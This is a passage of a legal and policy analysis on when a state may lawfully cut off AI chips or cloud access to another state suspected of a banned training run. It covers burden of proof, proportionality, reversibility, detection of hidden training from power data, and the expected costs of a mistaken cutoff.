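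The suspected state's own behaviour may have a larger effect. Under Article 39, reparation depends partly on whether the injured state, or the person for whom it claims, wilfully or negligently contributed to the injury. If a developer had bought chips through intermediaries to hide a lawful project from its competitors, a tribunal might reduce the compensation because this created suspicion. The case for a reduction would be stronger if the suspected state had ignored questions it could have answered in an hour.

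A refusal to allow an inspection could change who bears the risk. If the agreement obliged the suspected state to admit inspectors, the refusal would itself be a breach, regardless of how the machines were being used. The supplier state could take countermeasures in response, but it would have to demand an inspection and restore access once the inspectors were allowed in. A state that had demanded only the end of a training run that never took place could hardly claim afterwards that it had been enforcing the right to inspect.

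The mistaken cutoff is itself a breach, so the suspected state becomes the injured state and may take countermeasures of its own. It could, for example, suspend a treaty promise to export rare earths until the supplier state restored access and paid compensation. The usual conditions for countermeasures would apply.

An accused government that retaliated would also act at its own risk. A government normally knows more about its own data centres than a foreign government does, but a company or a military laboratory may have deceived it. If a state laboratory had carried out a banned training run, the chip cutoff could be a lawful countermeasure, and the retaliatory ban on rare earths would be a second breach. Each government might sincerely see itself as the victim and the other's latest step as a new wrong. Crawford quoted Riphagen's observation that nobody can definitively judge each "move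 and countermove" without settling the original dispute.

### Who has to prove the breach

In court, the suspected state would first have to show that the supplier state had promised access and withdrawn it, which the supplier state would probably admit. The supplier state would then have to justify the cutoff because, as CCDCOE notes, a state that takes a countermeasure has to prove that the conditions for it existed. If the evidence remained evenly balanced, the supplier state would lose. It could therefore owe compensation because it could not prove that a banned training run had happened, even if one had.

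The Commission justified this allocation of the burden partly by arguing that the state claiming an excuse is often the only one that fully knows the relevant facts. In a dispute over AI training, however, the suspected state or its companies have most of this information, because they control the computer logs, the saved files and the engineers who could explain them.

The International Court of Justice dealt with a similar imbalance in the Corfu Channel case (1949), after mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships. The Court held that Albania's exclusive control of its territory did not shift the burden of proof, but it allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. A supplier state could use the same reasoning to rely on electricity use and chip orders as evidence. It would have difficulty meeting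 that standard if a large service for lawful customers could explain the same signs.

Courts have not settled how strong the proof must be. CCDCOE reports that international tribunals tend to ask for "clear and convincing" evidence, a phrase used in the 1941 Trail Smelter arbitration about air pollution from a Canadian smelter. In practice, a party must persuade the tribunal that its claim is substantially more likely to be true than not. The standard depends on the forum, and the International Court of Justice has required fully conclusive evidence for exceptionally grave accusations, such as genocide.

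International law does not express these standards as percentages, but suppose the signs make a banned run 70 percent likely. The run is then more likely than not, yet a tribunal might not find the evidence clear and convincing. A government that acted on ten such suspicions should expect to be wrong in about three cases, and the own-risk rule would make it responsible in each of those where it had suspended an obligation. Better evidence lowers the chance of a mistake, but the government would still be responsible if it made one.

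Many governments deny that they must publish their evidence. Finland and the Czech Republic said so in their statements on cyber operations, and Dias finds no general duty of disclosure in international law. According to CCDCOE, Norway thought that a state should give its grounds for attribution to the state it holds responsible. Norway did not require a detailed technical account, which might reveal how the accusing state detects and intercepts operations. Canada rejected any duty to provide as much detail as a court would require.

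These positions concern what a state must reveal when it acts, and it still bears the burden of proof in a later case. If the supplier state learned of the run from an agent inside the company, it might have to choose between exposing the agent and losing the case. Secrecy also makes a mistake harder to correct early, because the suspected state cannot offer an innocent explanation for an electricity reading it has never seen. The supplier state could reduce this risk by privately sharing the facts that are easiest to check, such as the location of the data centre and the dates of the suspected run.

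### Who would decide

The Articles create no court for these disputes, so a tribunal can rule only if the two states have accepted its jurisdiction, usually through a treaty clause. Two disputes before the International Court of Justice show how such a clause can bring a claim of countermeasures before judges.

In 1995 Greece agreed not to block its northern neighbour, now called North Macedonia, from joining international organisations under the provisional name "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". In 2008 Greece objected to North Macedonia's admission to NATO, and North Macedonia went to the Court under a clause in the 1995 agreement. Greece denied breaking the agreement and argued that, even if it had, its objection was a countermeasure against several breaches by North Macedonia, including a failure to negotiate in good faith over the name.

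The Court rejected that defence in December 2011. It held that Greece had to prove the breaches it alleged, and found that Greece had proved only one, the North Macedonian army's use in 2004 of a symbol that the agreement prohibited. That use had ended the same year, and the Court was not persuaded that Greece had objected to North Macedonia's NATO membership in 2008 to stop it. A supplier state could fail in the same way if it proved a minor reporting violation but not the banned training run for which it had imposed the cutoff.

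The Court's only remedy was a declaration that Greece had violated the agreement, which it considered sufficient satisfaction. It saw no need to order Greece to refrain from similar objections in future. North Macedonia joined NATO only in 2020, after the two countries had settled the dispute over its name.

In June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to aircraft registered in Qatar. Qatar complained to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that oversees aviation treaties. The four states replied that they had taken countermeasures because Qatar had violated agreements on terrorism and interference in their affairs. They argued that an aviation body had no authority to decide such a dispute, and appealed to the International Court of Justice when the Council disagreed.

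The Court dismissed the appeals in two judgments in July 2020. It held that the Council had jurisdiction over a dispute about aviation even if a state might raise countermeasures as a defence. The Council could examine matters outside aviation, but only to decide the aviation dispute. The WTO Appellate Body had been much more reluctant to consider questions under other treaties in *Mexico – Soft Drinks*. If other tribunals follow the Court, the suspected state could bring its case under whichever treaty the cutoff violated, and the tribunal would have to decide whether the banned run had occurred.

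The judgments came three years after the airspace closures and decided only who could hear the case. The parties ended their dispute by a political agreement in January 2021, before the Council had ruled on the merits, so no tribunal in those proceedings decided whether Qatar had committed the alleged breaches or whether the four states owed it anything. A dispute over a training run that lasts a few weeks could take just as long.

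A court with jurisdiction could help sooner by ordering provisional measures, such as restoring cloud access under temporary inspection. When the International Law Commission debated countermeasures in 1996, its members disagreed about whether such orders from the International Court of Justice were binding. The Court held in 2001, in a case between Germany and the United States, that they were.

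Even a final judgment may not lead to payment. In 1986 the Court held that the United States owed Nicaragua reparation for several breaches, including the trade embargo. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution that called for compliance with the judgment. Nicaragua withdrew its claim in 1991, before the Court had fixed an amount.

The own-risk rule therefore deters some states much more than others. A supplier state that has accepted a tribunal's jurisdiction, or that depends on goods from the suspected state, has to expect a judgment or countermeasures if it is wrong about the breach. A powerful supplier state with neither constraint may legally owe the same compensation but never pay it. Its main losses would be political, since other parties might stop relying on its promise of chips and build their own supply.

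## How far a cutoff may go and when it must end

A supplier state that was right about the banned run can still act unlawfully if its cutoff goes too far. Under the ILC Articles, a countermeasure must aim at compliance, be temporary and as reversible as possible, stay in proportion to the injury, leave certain basic duties untouched, and end once the other state has complied. Czechoslovakia failed the proportionality test in its dispute with Hungary over dams on the Danube, even though Hungary had broken their treaty first.

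### The diversion of the Danube

The International Court of Justice's *Case concerning Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997) arose from a 1977 treaty to build dams for electricity, flood control and shipping. Hungary stopped work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and later abandoned its part of the project, arguing that the project endangered the environment and Budapest's drinking water. The Court accepted that Hungary had an essential interest in its environment, but found the dangers too uncertain in 1989 to excuse Hungary. Hungary also had other options, such as treating the river water before people drank it.

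Czechoslovakia had nearly finished its works at Gabčíkovo and stood to lose a great deal if they stayed idle. It repeatedly asked Hungary to resume work, and warned in October 1989 that it would otherwise build a substitute on its own territory. Talks failed, and in November 1991 it began building a dam at Čunovo, where both banks were Czechoslovak. In October 1992 workers closed the riverbed with stones and concrete, and 80 to 90 percent of the Danube's water went into a canal that fed the Gabčíkovo power plant.

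Slovakia inherited the dispute when Czechoslovakia split. It argued mainly that the diversion was lawful because it stayed as close as possible to the original plan and limited the losses Hungary had caused. Its fallback was that the diversion was a countermeasure. The Court agreed that Czechoslovakia had answered a real breach and had called on Hungary to comply, but it held that the diversion was disproportionate because Czechoslovakia had taken sole control of a shared river and deprived Hungary of its right to a fair share of the water, with continuing effects on the ecology of a Hungarian floodplain. Hungary had agreed in 1977 to divert the water, but only in a joint scheme with shared benefits, and it did not lose its share of the river by leaving the scheme.

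*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Vereshchetin* (1997) argued that Czechoslovakia was fully entitled to divert the river as a countermeasure for as long as Hungary persisted in its violations. The majority held that each country had to compensate the other for the damage it had caused, so Slovakia owed compensation for an excessive response to Hungary's breach.

A supplier state could try to distinguish its case because Hungary's right to a share of the Danube did not depend on the 1977 treaty, whereas the suspected state has a claim to new chips only under a promise or a trade rule. The distinction is weaker for chips that have already arrived, because disabling them would deprive the suspected state or its companies of the use of property they own, which is closer to taking Hungary's water.

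### What proportionality compares

Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights in question. This proportionality requirement has a firmer basis in custom than the duty to give notice. In 2002, the WTO Appellate Body called it a recognised principle of customary law and noted that the United States had acknowledged a rule of proportionality.

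Money is only part of the comparison. If the supplier state holds back 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip rents for $2 an hour, the suspected state loses computing worth about $43 million. But a banned training run may have caused no financial loss to compare with that figure. The International Law Commission explained that the comparison also covers the importance of the interest that the broken rule protects and the effects on the responsible state's rights. In the Danube case the Court did not compare sums of money, and the Air Services tribunal weighed a principle of aviation policy alongside the airlines' losses.

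The proportionality test used to be looser. In the Naulilaa case of 1928, about German reprisals in Portugal's African colonies, the tribunal condemned only reprisals "out of all proportion" to the act that provoked them. In 2001 the International Law Commission required countermeasures to be proportionate, rather than just not disproportionate, because it feared the negative wording would leave too much latitude. It also thought a countermeasure was more likely to be proportionate if it concerned the same obligation as the breach or a closely related one. Restricting computing power in response to banned computing is therefore easier to defend than closing ports to the suspected state's ships.

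Governments disagree about whether a state may go further when modest pressure fails. Dias reports that the United States, Ireland and Japan have argued that proportionality should take into account what is necessary to make the wrongdoer comply. On that view, a countermeasure could be more serious than the original breach if nothing less would work. The Commission rejected this argument, and Dias agrees because it could legitimise excessive measures and escalate disputes. In a 2009 dispute over US cotton subsidies, WTO arbitrators similarly held that the aim of inducing compliance does not by itself determine how large a countermeasure may be.

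The US view would suit a supplier state facing a large and stubborn opponent, but it would also let a state justify ever harsher measures by pointing to the failure of earlier ones. Under the Commission's view, the strongest measures the law allows may sometimes be too weak to stop the training run.

### Pressure and punishment

According to Dias, a countermeasure that can no longer end the breach or obtain reparation is unlawful. If the run has ended, the developer has deleted the model and the suspected state has paid compensation, a continued cutoff would be punishment. The supplier state also could not normally continue it just to get an apology. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that a state could take countermeasures when all it was still owed was satisfaction, such as an apology.

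A supplier state with its own AI companies may have more than one motive for a cutoff and can expect questions about this. If its ministers told voters that the cutoff would keep a rival's industry years behind, a tribunal could use those statements as evidence that the state was not seeking compliance. The Commission noted that a clearly excessive measure may also suggest a punitive purpose.

### What each cutoff can give back

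Article 49 also limits countermeasures to suspending duties "for the time being", and requires states, as far as possible, to choose measures that let them resume those duties later. The Commission borrowed this idea from the law of treaties, under which a state that suspends a treaty must not make the treaty impossible to revive. A state with several lawful and effective options must pick one it can reverse, but Dias adds that it need not pick the most reversible.

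| Cutoff | What the supplier state can restore | What it cannot give back |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing one job on rented machines | Access within hours, and the run can resume from a saved checkpoint | The length of the pause and any work done since the checkpoint |
| Suspending all of a country's cloud access | Access within hours, if the providers have kept the data | Business that customers lost in the meantime |
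| Holding back chips | The same chips or equivalent ones | Months of use from chips that last only a few years |
| Locking chips remotely | The use of the chips, if the lock works as designed | The time they stood idle |
| Destroying or permanently disabling chips | Money or replacements | The hardware and the time needed to replace it |

Almost every cutoff causes delay, but delay alone does not make a cutoff unlawful. Dias gives the example of suspending aviation rights, which may cause an airline to lose revenue for good. However, a supplier state can carelessly make a reversible measure irreversible. If a cloud company deletes a suspended customer's files after 30 days, as its standard contract may allow, the suspension destroys the training run instead of pausing it. An order to suspend access should therefore also require the company to keep the files.

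Destroying hardware is the hardest measure to defend. The Commission considered that irreparable damage to the responsible state could amount to punishment. Permanently disabling chips would also have to be proportionate, and it would destroy hardware that could do years of lawful work after the run had ended. The measure would have to be proportionate even if, as a supplier state might argue, nothing else would stop the run because engineers in the suspected state could remove a temporary lock.

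### Frozen and confiscated Russian assets

The dispute over Russia's central bank reserves depends on the difference between withholding property and taking it. The EU froze Russian government assets after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and in December 2025 it agreed to keep them frozen indefinitely. Euroclear, a Belgian company that safeguards securities for investors, holds €204 billion of them, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026). Euroclear invests the money and has passed about €8 billion of the proceeds to the EU since July 2024 to support Ukraine.

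The assets were still frozen in late November 2026. A plan to use them failed in December 2025, when Belgium objected to the legal and financial risks. The Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament* (2026) reports that Euroclear told a parliamentary hearing on 19 November that the latest proposals were still not viable. According to Fakti's *The EU Will Keep Russian Assets Frozen Until Moscow Pays Reparations*, the EU is instead lending Ukraine up to €90 billion, which Ukraine must repay only after Russia pays reparations. The EU reserves the right to use the assets to repay the loan if Russia refuses to pay.

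A freeze on Russian assets fits Article 49 fairly well, leaving aside whether states other than Ukraine may take countermeasures at all. Reparation is a permitted aim, Russia can end the freeze by paying it, and the EU can return the money. Opponents of confiscation argue that it cannot be a countermeasure because it is irreversible. Dias replies that the Articles require reversibility only as far as possible, and that a government could in theory repay seized cash. But she warns that irreversible measures could easily amount to punishment. Supporters of confiscation want to use the funds at once to repair and prevent harm, but Russia would have less reason to comply if Ukraine had already spent the money.

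Holding a shipment of chips resembles the freeze, while selling the chips to another customer resembles confiscation. However, a government can repay a frozen deposit with interest, while a chip it releases after three years may be nearly obsolete. A long embargo on chips can therefore do more lasting damage than an equally long freeze on money, even if the supplier state eventually delivers every chip.

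### Duties that a cutoff may not touch

Article 50 lists duties that a countermeasure may never breach. The most important is the ban on the threat or use of force, so an air strike on a data centre could never be a countermeasure, even if the other state's breach were certain. In 2007 an arbitral tribunal rejected Suriname's attempt to justify a military threat against Guyana as a countermeasure. Dias thinks the ban also rules out cyber operations that amount to even a low level of force. A remote command that made chips overheat and burn might fall under it, though states have not agreed on when a cyber operation counts as force.

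A supplier state must also follow any dispute settlement procedure that covers the case. If the AI agreement provides for arbitration, the state may suspend chip deliveries but not the arbitration clause, since the arbitrators may have to decide whether the suspension was lawful. Embassies, diplomats and their archives are also protected. If officials have a cloud company suspend service to its customers, they may not then search the suspected state's embassy files on the same machines.

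The protection of "fundamental human rights" is less clear, because the Commission did not define the term. Dias reports general agreement that the term covers rights such as the right to life and freedom from torture. She argues that a countermeasure cannot excuse a breach of any human rights duty that binds the state taking it. In 1997 a UN committee on economic and social rights distinguished between pressure on a country's governing elite and suffering among its most vulnerable people. A chip embargo mostly affects companies and laboratories, whereas a broad cloud suspension could affect patients within minutes.

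### Hospitals and other customers

Cloud companies group their data centres into regions, each serving many unrelated customers. If the supplier state ordered a whole region to close to stop one training run, it might also disconnect hospitals, banks and firms in other countries. The harm could resemble that of the ransomware attacks on Costa Rica in 2022, when doctors could not open medical records, which delayed treatment, and exporters lost millions of dollars. Lawyers dispute how far a state owes human rights duties to patients abroad, but such harm would also count against the cutoff under Article 51.

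International law excuses a countermeasure only towards the responsible state, so a cutoff's effects on customers in third countries must be judged separately. In a July 2001 draft of its commentary, the International Law Commission gave the example of a state that suspends another's transit rights. Third states that suffer as a result cannot complain unless the suspending state had promised them that transit would continue. Similarly, a cutoff might disable a hospital's records system in a neighbouring country without breaching international law towards that country. But if the state imposing the cutoff had promised the neighbour access in a trade agreement, it would be in breach even if the suspected state was guilty.

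### Claims by foreign companies

The cases over Mexico's soft drink tax applied the same distinction to investors. In Corn Products, the tribunal reasoned in 2008 that a countermeasure may harm outsiders' interests but cannot remove their rights, and it counted NAFTA's investor protections among those rights.

Another reason the tribunal rejected Mexico's defence was that it had no jurisdiction to decide whether the United States, which was not a party to the case, had broken NAFTA. Mexico therefore could not establish the prior breach that it needed. If a foreign owner sued a supplier state over a closed data centre, the supplier could likewise lose despite excellent evidence of the banned run, because the suspected state would not be a party to the case.

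The Archer Daniels Midland tribunal was open to the defence in principle, but found the tax disproportionate because Mexico could have put pressure on the United States in ways that did not impair investor protection. Even under this more lenient approach, a supplier state would be wise to spare foreign-owned businesses on its territory if withholding new chips would work as well. Corn Products is the safer guide where an investment treaty gives companies their own rights, because it follows the Commission's treatment of third parties.

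Companies that carry out a cutoff may lose money too. Euroclear reported direct costs of €233 million in 2026 from the sanctions on Russia and Russia's response, including €162 million set aside for claims in Russian courts. A cloud provider with offices in the suspected state could face similar lawsuits.

### An injury of unknown size

A state that acts on suspicion cannot know how much pressure is proportionate, because it does not know how large the injury is or whether there is one. The suspected training run might be 5 percent over the limit or a hundred times the limit.

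Article 51 refers to the injury a state has suffered, not one it fears, so it does not support justifying a cutoff by multiplying the feared harm by its probability. Under that calculation, a 10 percent chance of a run that would cause $1 trillion in damage is an expected loss of $100 billion, which would seem to justify almost any cutoff. The supplier state has a better argument under the article's other two factors, because the gravity of a breach can reflect the danger that the parties wanted to prevent, and the rights in question can include the security of all of them. But it would have to explain why this particular run was dangerous.

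Dias notes that a review of a countermeasure should consider the circumstances the injured state faced when it acted. This allows some tolerance for a state that reasonably overestimated a real run, although the own-risk rule allows none for a state that mistakenly believed a run existed. The tolerance would end once better information arrived. If inspectors found an excess of 5 percent, the supplier state would have to reduce a cutoff it had designed for something much worse.

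### The case for starting narrow

These limits are all reasons to start with the narrowest measure that could work, such as pausing only the suspicious job. Such a measure is easy to reverse, affects few outsiders, and keeps compensation low if the suspicion is false. The suspected state may also accept it more readily, since its government can allow an inspection without appearing to give in to an embargo.

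A narrow measure may fail. A developer that loses one block of rented machines can move the training run elsewhere, and it now knows it is being watched. If the supplier state increases the pressure step by step over several weeks, the run may finish before the strongest step takes effect.

The Articles partly allow for this reply. A state has to prefer a reversible measure only among those that are effective, so it need not try one it has good reason to think useless. If the supplier state knew that the developer had machines waiting in two other countries, it could suspend access to all three sites at once, which would still be much narrower than a national embargo. Without such knowledge, the fear that the run might move only weakly supports a broad cutoff, because the same fear would arise in every case.

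### When the cutoff must end

Article 53 requires a state to end its countermeasures as soon as the other state has stopped its breach and made reparation. If the suspected state ended the training run but kept a model it had a duty to delete, the supplier state could continue some pressure. That pressure would have to be proportionate to the obligations still unmet. A cutoff that was reasonable while the run continued might be excessive as a way to collect compensation.

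The two governments may disagree about whether the wrongdoer has complied. In a dispute over hormone-treated beef, the European Communities claimed to have corrected their breach of WTO rules, but the United States and Canada kept up their trade retaliation. In 2008 the WTO Appellate Body relied on Article 53 in holding that countermeasures may continue until the wrongdoer has fully complied. The supplier state would therefore not have to restore access after an announcement that a training run had stopped if the run was still going.

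The supplier state also bears the risk of misjudging when the cutoff must end. If the suspected state had fully complied by 1 March but the supplier state restored access only on 1 June, the cutoff would have been unlawful for those three months, even if it had been a lawful response to a real breach before 1 March. The supplier state may not add new conditions before it resumes what it promised.

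## A worked case of a suspected training run

Suppose the agreement bans training runs of more than 10^25 operations, and a developer in the suspected state begins a run of 10^26, ten times the limit. It uses 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. These figures are illustrative, but they can be roughly checked against data on real runs and rental prices.

### How long the run takes

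The length of a run is the total number of operations divided by the number the chips perform per second. That rate is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they reach in practice. At an assumed utilisation of 40 percent, the 100,000 chips together perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second. They finish the run in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and pass the limit on the third day.

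If the supplier state discovers the run on day 15, the breach is well under way and two weeks of training remain. Negotiations lasting 60 days would end on day 75, more than six weeks after the developer had the finished model. The ILC Articles do not require a state to wait for negotiations to end, but an AI agreement with a fixed consultation period might.

Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles data on AI models, estimates that xAI trained Grok 3 with 3.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. At that average speed, 10^26 operations would take about 26 days, so the example is realistic for a developer with one of the largest clusters. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, released in 2024, at about a ninth of that speed and would have needed almost eight months for 10^26 operations.

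| Run | Length | Time left on day 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation | 29 days | 14 days |
| The same run at 30% utilisation | 39 days | 24 days |
| The same run at 50% utilisation | 23 days | 8 days |
| 10^26 operations on 15,000 chips that are twice as fast, at 40% utilisation | 96 days | 81 days |
| Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10^25 operations) | 89 days | 74 days |
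| Grok 3 (3.5 × 10^26 operations) | 90 days | 75 days |

The row with 15,000 chips matches the size of Tencent's rental through a Japanese provider. INF Tech's smaller rental of 2,300 chips would need almost two years for the same run. Tan considers that cluster large enough to fine-tune (further train) an existing advanced model, but far too small to train a new one. A rented run of 10^26 operations could therefore last for months, and a supplier state that found it on day 15 would struggle to argue that it had no time to give a day's notice.

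Training runs for the largest language models have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. Longer runs give the supplier state more time to investigate and negotiate. But a developer that knows it is breaking a ban has a reason to finish quickly, so the length of ordinary commercial runs may overstate the time available.

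### What each cutoff would stop

If the developer rents all 100,000 chips from companies in the supplier state, a suspension on day 15 stops the run at about 5.2 × 10^25 operations. That is already five times the limit, and the run's saved files may contain a capable model. Under the urgency test, the suspension preserves the supplier state's chance to prevent the second half of the run and to keep those files from leaving the country.

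An export ban cannot slow a run whose chips have all arrived. It could at most keep the developer from adding more chips during the run, which Epoch AI thinks can be done with some engineering effort. If another 20,000 chips were due to join the run on day 15, they would cut the remaining time from 13.9 days to 11.6, so blocking them would delay the finished model by little more than two days. The ban would preserve the supplier state's ability to withhold chips that were about to ship, but no real chance of stopping this run.

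A suspension can also fail if the run is spread over several places. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 each trained on more than one cluster, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. If only half of the 100,000 chips were in the supplier state and the developer could continue on the other half, the remaining two weeks of training would take four. The supplier state would gain two weeks for an inspection but would still need another country's help to stop the run.

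A run on rented chips is also easier to investigate. Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what their customers compute, but Tan notes that they are technically able to. Tan also notes that US surveillance law lets the government collect intelligence on foreigners abroad from US cloud providers. If the suspected state uses its own chips, the supplier state has a weaker tool and probably weaker evidence. Its evidence would have to come from inspectors or from measurements taken outside the chips.

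### Telling training from lawful work

Recent experiments can distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) with high accuracy when nobody is trying to hide what they are running. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI computing. A classifier separated training from inference and from other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not encountered. Training was especially easy to recognise when the software was updating the model's internal numbers.

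In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings from the chips' own counters, such as power, temperature and memory use, to detect training. On undisguised work across nine types of Nvidia chip, their classifier was 98.2 percent accurate and mistook 3.06 percent of the samples of other work for training. The method depends on counters that the operator cannot falsify, so a suspected state that controls the hardware would first have to accept tamper-resistant chips or software.

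An inspector could avoid some of these problems by learning how the site's own machines behave during lawful work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors could measure chips' power draw while checking that the chips were running an approved model. Later, the inspectors would only have to watch for departures from that record. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a similar method on one H200. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training that he had inserted between periods of declared inference, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

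One false alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate. But if 100,000 chips each raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour and would have to look for patterns across many chips. The record of lawful work also has to be complete. When Kimpson included only one type of inference in it, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. A government could therefore look guilty just because it forgot to declare one lawful activity.

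A meter on the power line serving a whole data centre would be less intrusive. During a large training run, thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, searched for this rhythm in simulated power readings. They detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

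At that rate, a lawful site checked every five minutes would trigger about three false alarms a day. Combining the readings over a whole day produced false alarms on only 3 of 2,000 simulated lawful days. Disguising the training lowered the detection rate, but the most effective disguise tested required nearly twice as much computing to train an equally good model. The main weakness of these results is that nobody has yet confirmed them with readings from a real facility.

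Kimpson and colleagues also list lawful activities that could produce the same rhythm, including processing users' prompts under sustained load and running large batches of automated tests on a finished model. A data centre that runs models for customers, which is the innocent explanation in the supplier state's case, could therefore set off the detector.

A meter already in place might detect the training on the first day. The run would not pass the limit for another two days, so a countermeasure could still be premature.

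### From an alarm to evidence of a breach

Even a correct alarm shows only that someone is training a model. The agreement might allow fine-tuning and smaller runs, which would also trigger the detector. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that the detector cannot identify which run a signal belongs to or measure how large that run is. Ten permitted runs on one site might therefore be hard to distinguish from a single prohibited one.

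Total energy use is an imprecise measure of a run's size. The energy used per operation varies with the type of arithmetic, the data and the chip's voltage, so the same total is consistent with very different amounts of computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared computing a perfect power meter could fail to rule out, as a share of what the machines could do at their declared type of arithmetic. Using measurements from Nvidia's older A100 chip, they put the worst case at 116 percent. The share fell to 5.9 percent when the inspector had much more access, including the ability to repeat the declared work under the same conditions.

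If the lower figure also held for the 100,000 chips in the example, the unexplained share would be 5.9 × 10^18 operations per second, enough to reach the limit of 10^25 in about 20 days. This is an upper bound, so it does not show that a developer could hide that much. But it means the supplier state could not prove from power readings alone that a run had stayed within the limit. The state would need computer logs, saved files or an inspection to establish the run's size.

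A meter also would not help at a site that inspectors do not know about. Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat undeclared work on declared clusters and work on undeclared clusters as separate problems, and warn that small violations of each kind could add up to a large one.

The value of an alarm also depends on how common violations are. Suppose inspectors monitor 10,000 data centres and 1 percent of them are secretly training models. If each site gets one test with the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured on undisguised work, the test flags about 99 of the 100 guilty sites. It also flags about 303 of the 9,900 innocent ones, so about one alarm in four is correct. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, about 91 percent of alarms would be correct.

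These calculations treat all secret training as prohibited. In the first case, if half the sites that were training had stayed within the limit, the chance that an alarm indicated a breach would fall from 25 percent to about 12 percent. A government that heard only that the detector was 98 percent accurate could easily overestimate the strength of its evidence.

### What a mistaken suspension costs

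If the supplier state suspends 100,000 chips for 14 days, the developer loses 33.6 million chip-hours, worth $67 million to $101 million at $2 to $3 each. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives more exact prices for Nvidia's H100, whose peak speed is close to that of the chips in the example. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, which would put the loss at about $92 million. The median advertised price was $3.53, which would put it at about $119 million.

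The loss would depend on the terms of the contract. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports a Chinese provider's quote of about 14.58 yuan per chip-hour for a five-year lease of H100s. At that price, the loss would be 490 million yuan, or roughly $70 million at seven yuan to the dollar.

The date and the type of chip also matter. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rental prices had risen since January by 35 percent for the H100 and 160 percent for the H200. A tribunal might soon have better evidence of market value, because S&P Global Energy has announced daily assessments of US rental prices for four types of Nvidia chip.

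Rent is only a rough measure of what the developer loses. If the developer owes no rent during the suspension, it saves that money but loses the use of the machines. It may still have to pay its engineers, launch a product late and compensate its own customers. If the machines were serving a finished model, the lost sales could be worth much more than the rent. Replacing 100,000 chips at short notice would also be expensive and might not be possible.

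The supplier state's economy would also suffer losses that the suspected state could not claim, such as the cloud company's lost income. The $100 million figure is therefore convenient for a calculation, but a mistake could actually cost several times more.

### When a cutoff pays

Let p be the probability that the suspected state has committed a breach. A justified cutoff brings the supplier state a benefit B, the value of the harm prevented, and a mistaken one brings it a loss L. The supplier state's expected gain from a cutoff is therefore pB − (1 − p)L, which is positive when p is greater than L/(L + B).

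Suppose L is $100 million. If stopping the run is worth $300 million, a cutoff is worthwhile when a breach is more than 25 percent likely. If stopping the run is worth $10 billion, the threshold falls to about 1 percent. A government that feared a trillion-dollar disaster would have reason to act at a probability of one in 10,000, and a jump in one data centre's electricity use might persuade it.

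The own-risk rule thus makes a state liable for its mistakes but does not set how much evidence it needs before acting. Compensation depends on the damage the cutoff does to the innocent state, so it does not increase with the harm the supplier state feared. The rule may restrain a government that suspects a modest breach, but it hardly restrains one that fears a catastrophe, and the government itself decides how large B is.

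A low threshold describes only the supplier state's incentive and does not make a mistaken cutoff lawful.

B also has to reflect what the cutoff can achieve. If a suspension has only an even chance of stopping the run, a benefit of $300 million becomes $150 million and the threshold rises from 25 to 40 percent. An export ban that delays a finished model by two days may be worth very little. If its benefit were $10 million and the cost of a mistake stayed the same, the ban would be worthwhile only if a breach were about 91 percent likely.

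### Retaliation, trust and unpaid compensation

Other costs can change the threshold more than the price of computing does.

| Assumption | Threshold if B is $300 million | Threshold if B is $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake costs $100 million in compensation | 25% | 1% |
| The supplier state has a one-in-ten chance of having to pay | 3% | 0.1% |
| A mistake also costs $900 million in lost trust | 77% | 9% |
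| Retaliation costs $1 billion whether or not there was a breach | A cutoff never pays | 11% |

The second row describes a supplier state that expects to avoid or ignore a judgment. The compensation it expects to pay falls to $10 million, and the own-risk rule has almost no effect on its decision.

Even when the supplier state is right, a guilty government can deny the breach and retaliate. If retaliation does harm R in either case, the threshold becomes (L + R)/(L + B). When the United States extended its export controls in 2025 to majority-owned subsidiaries of Chinese companies, China imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports, although Tan notes that US tariffs also contributed to that decision. The two governments then suspended these measures for a year. China makes 93 percent of the world's rare earth magnets, which the US defence industry needs, so it could apply the same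 pressure again.

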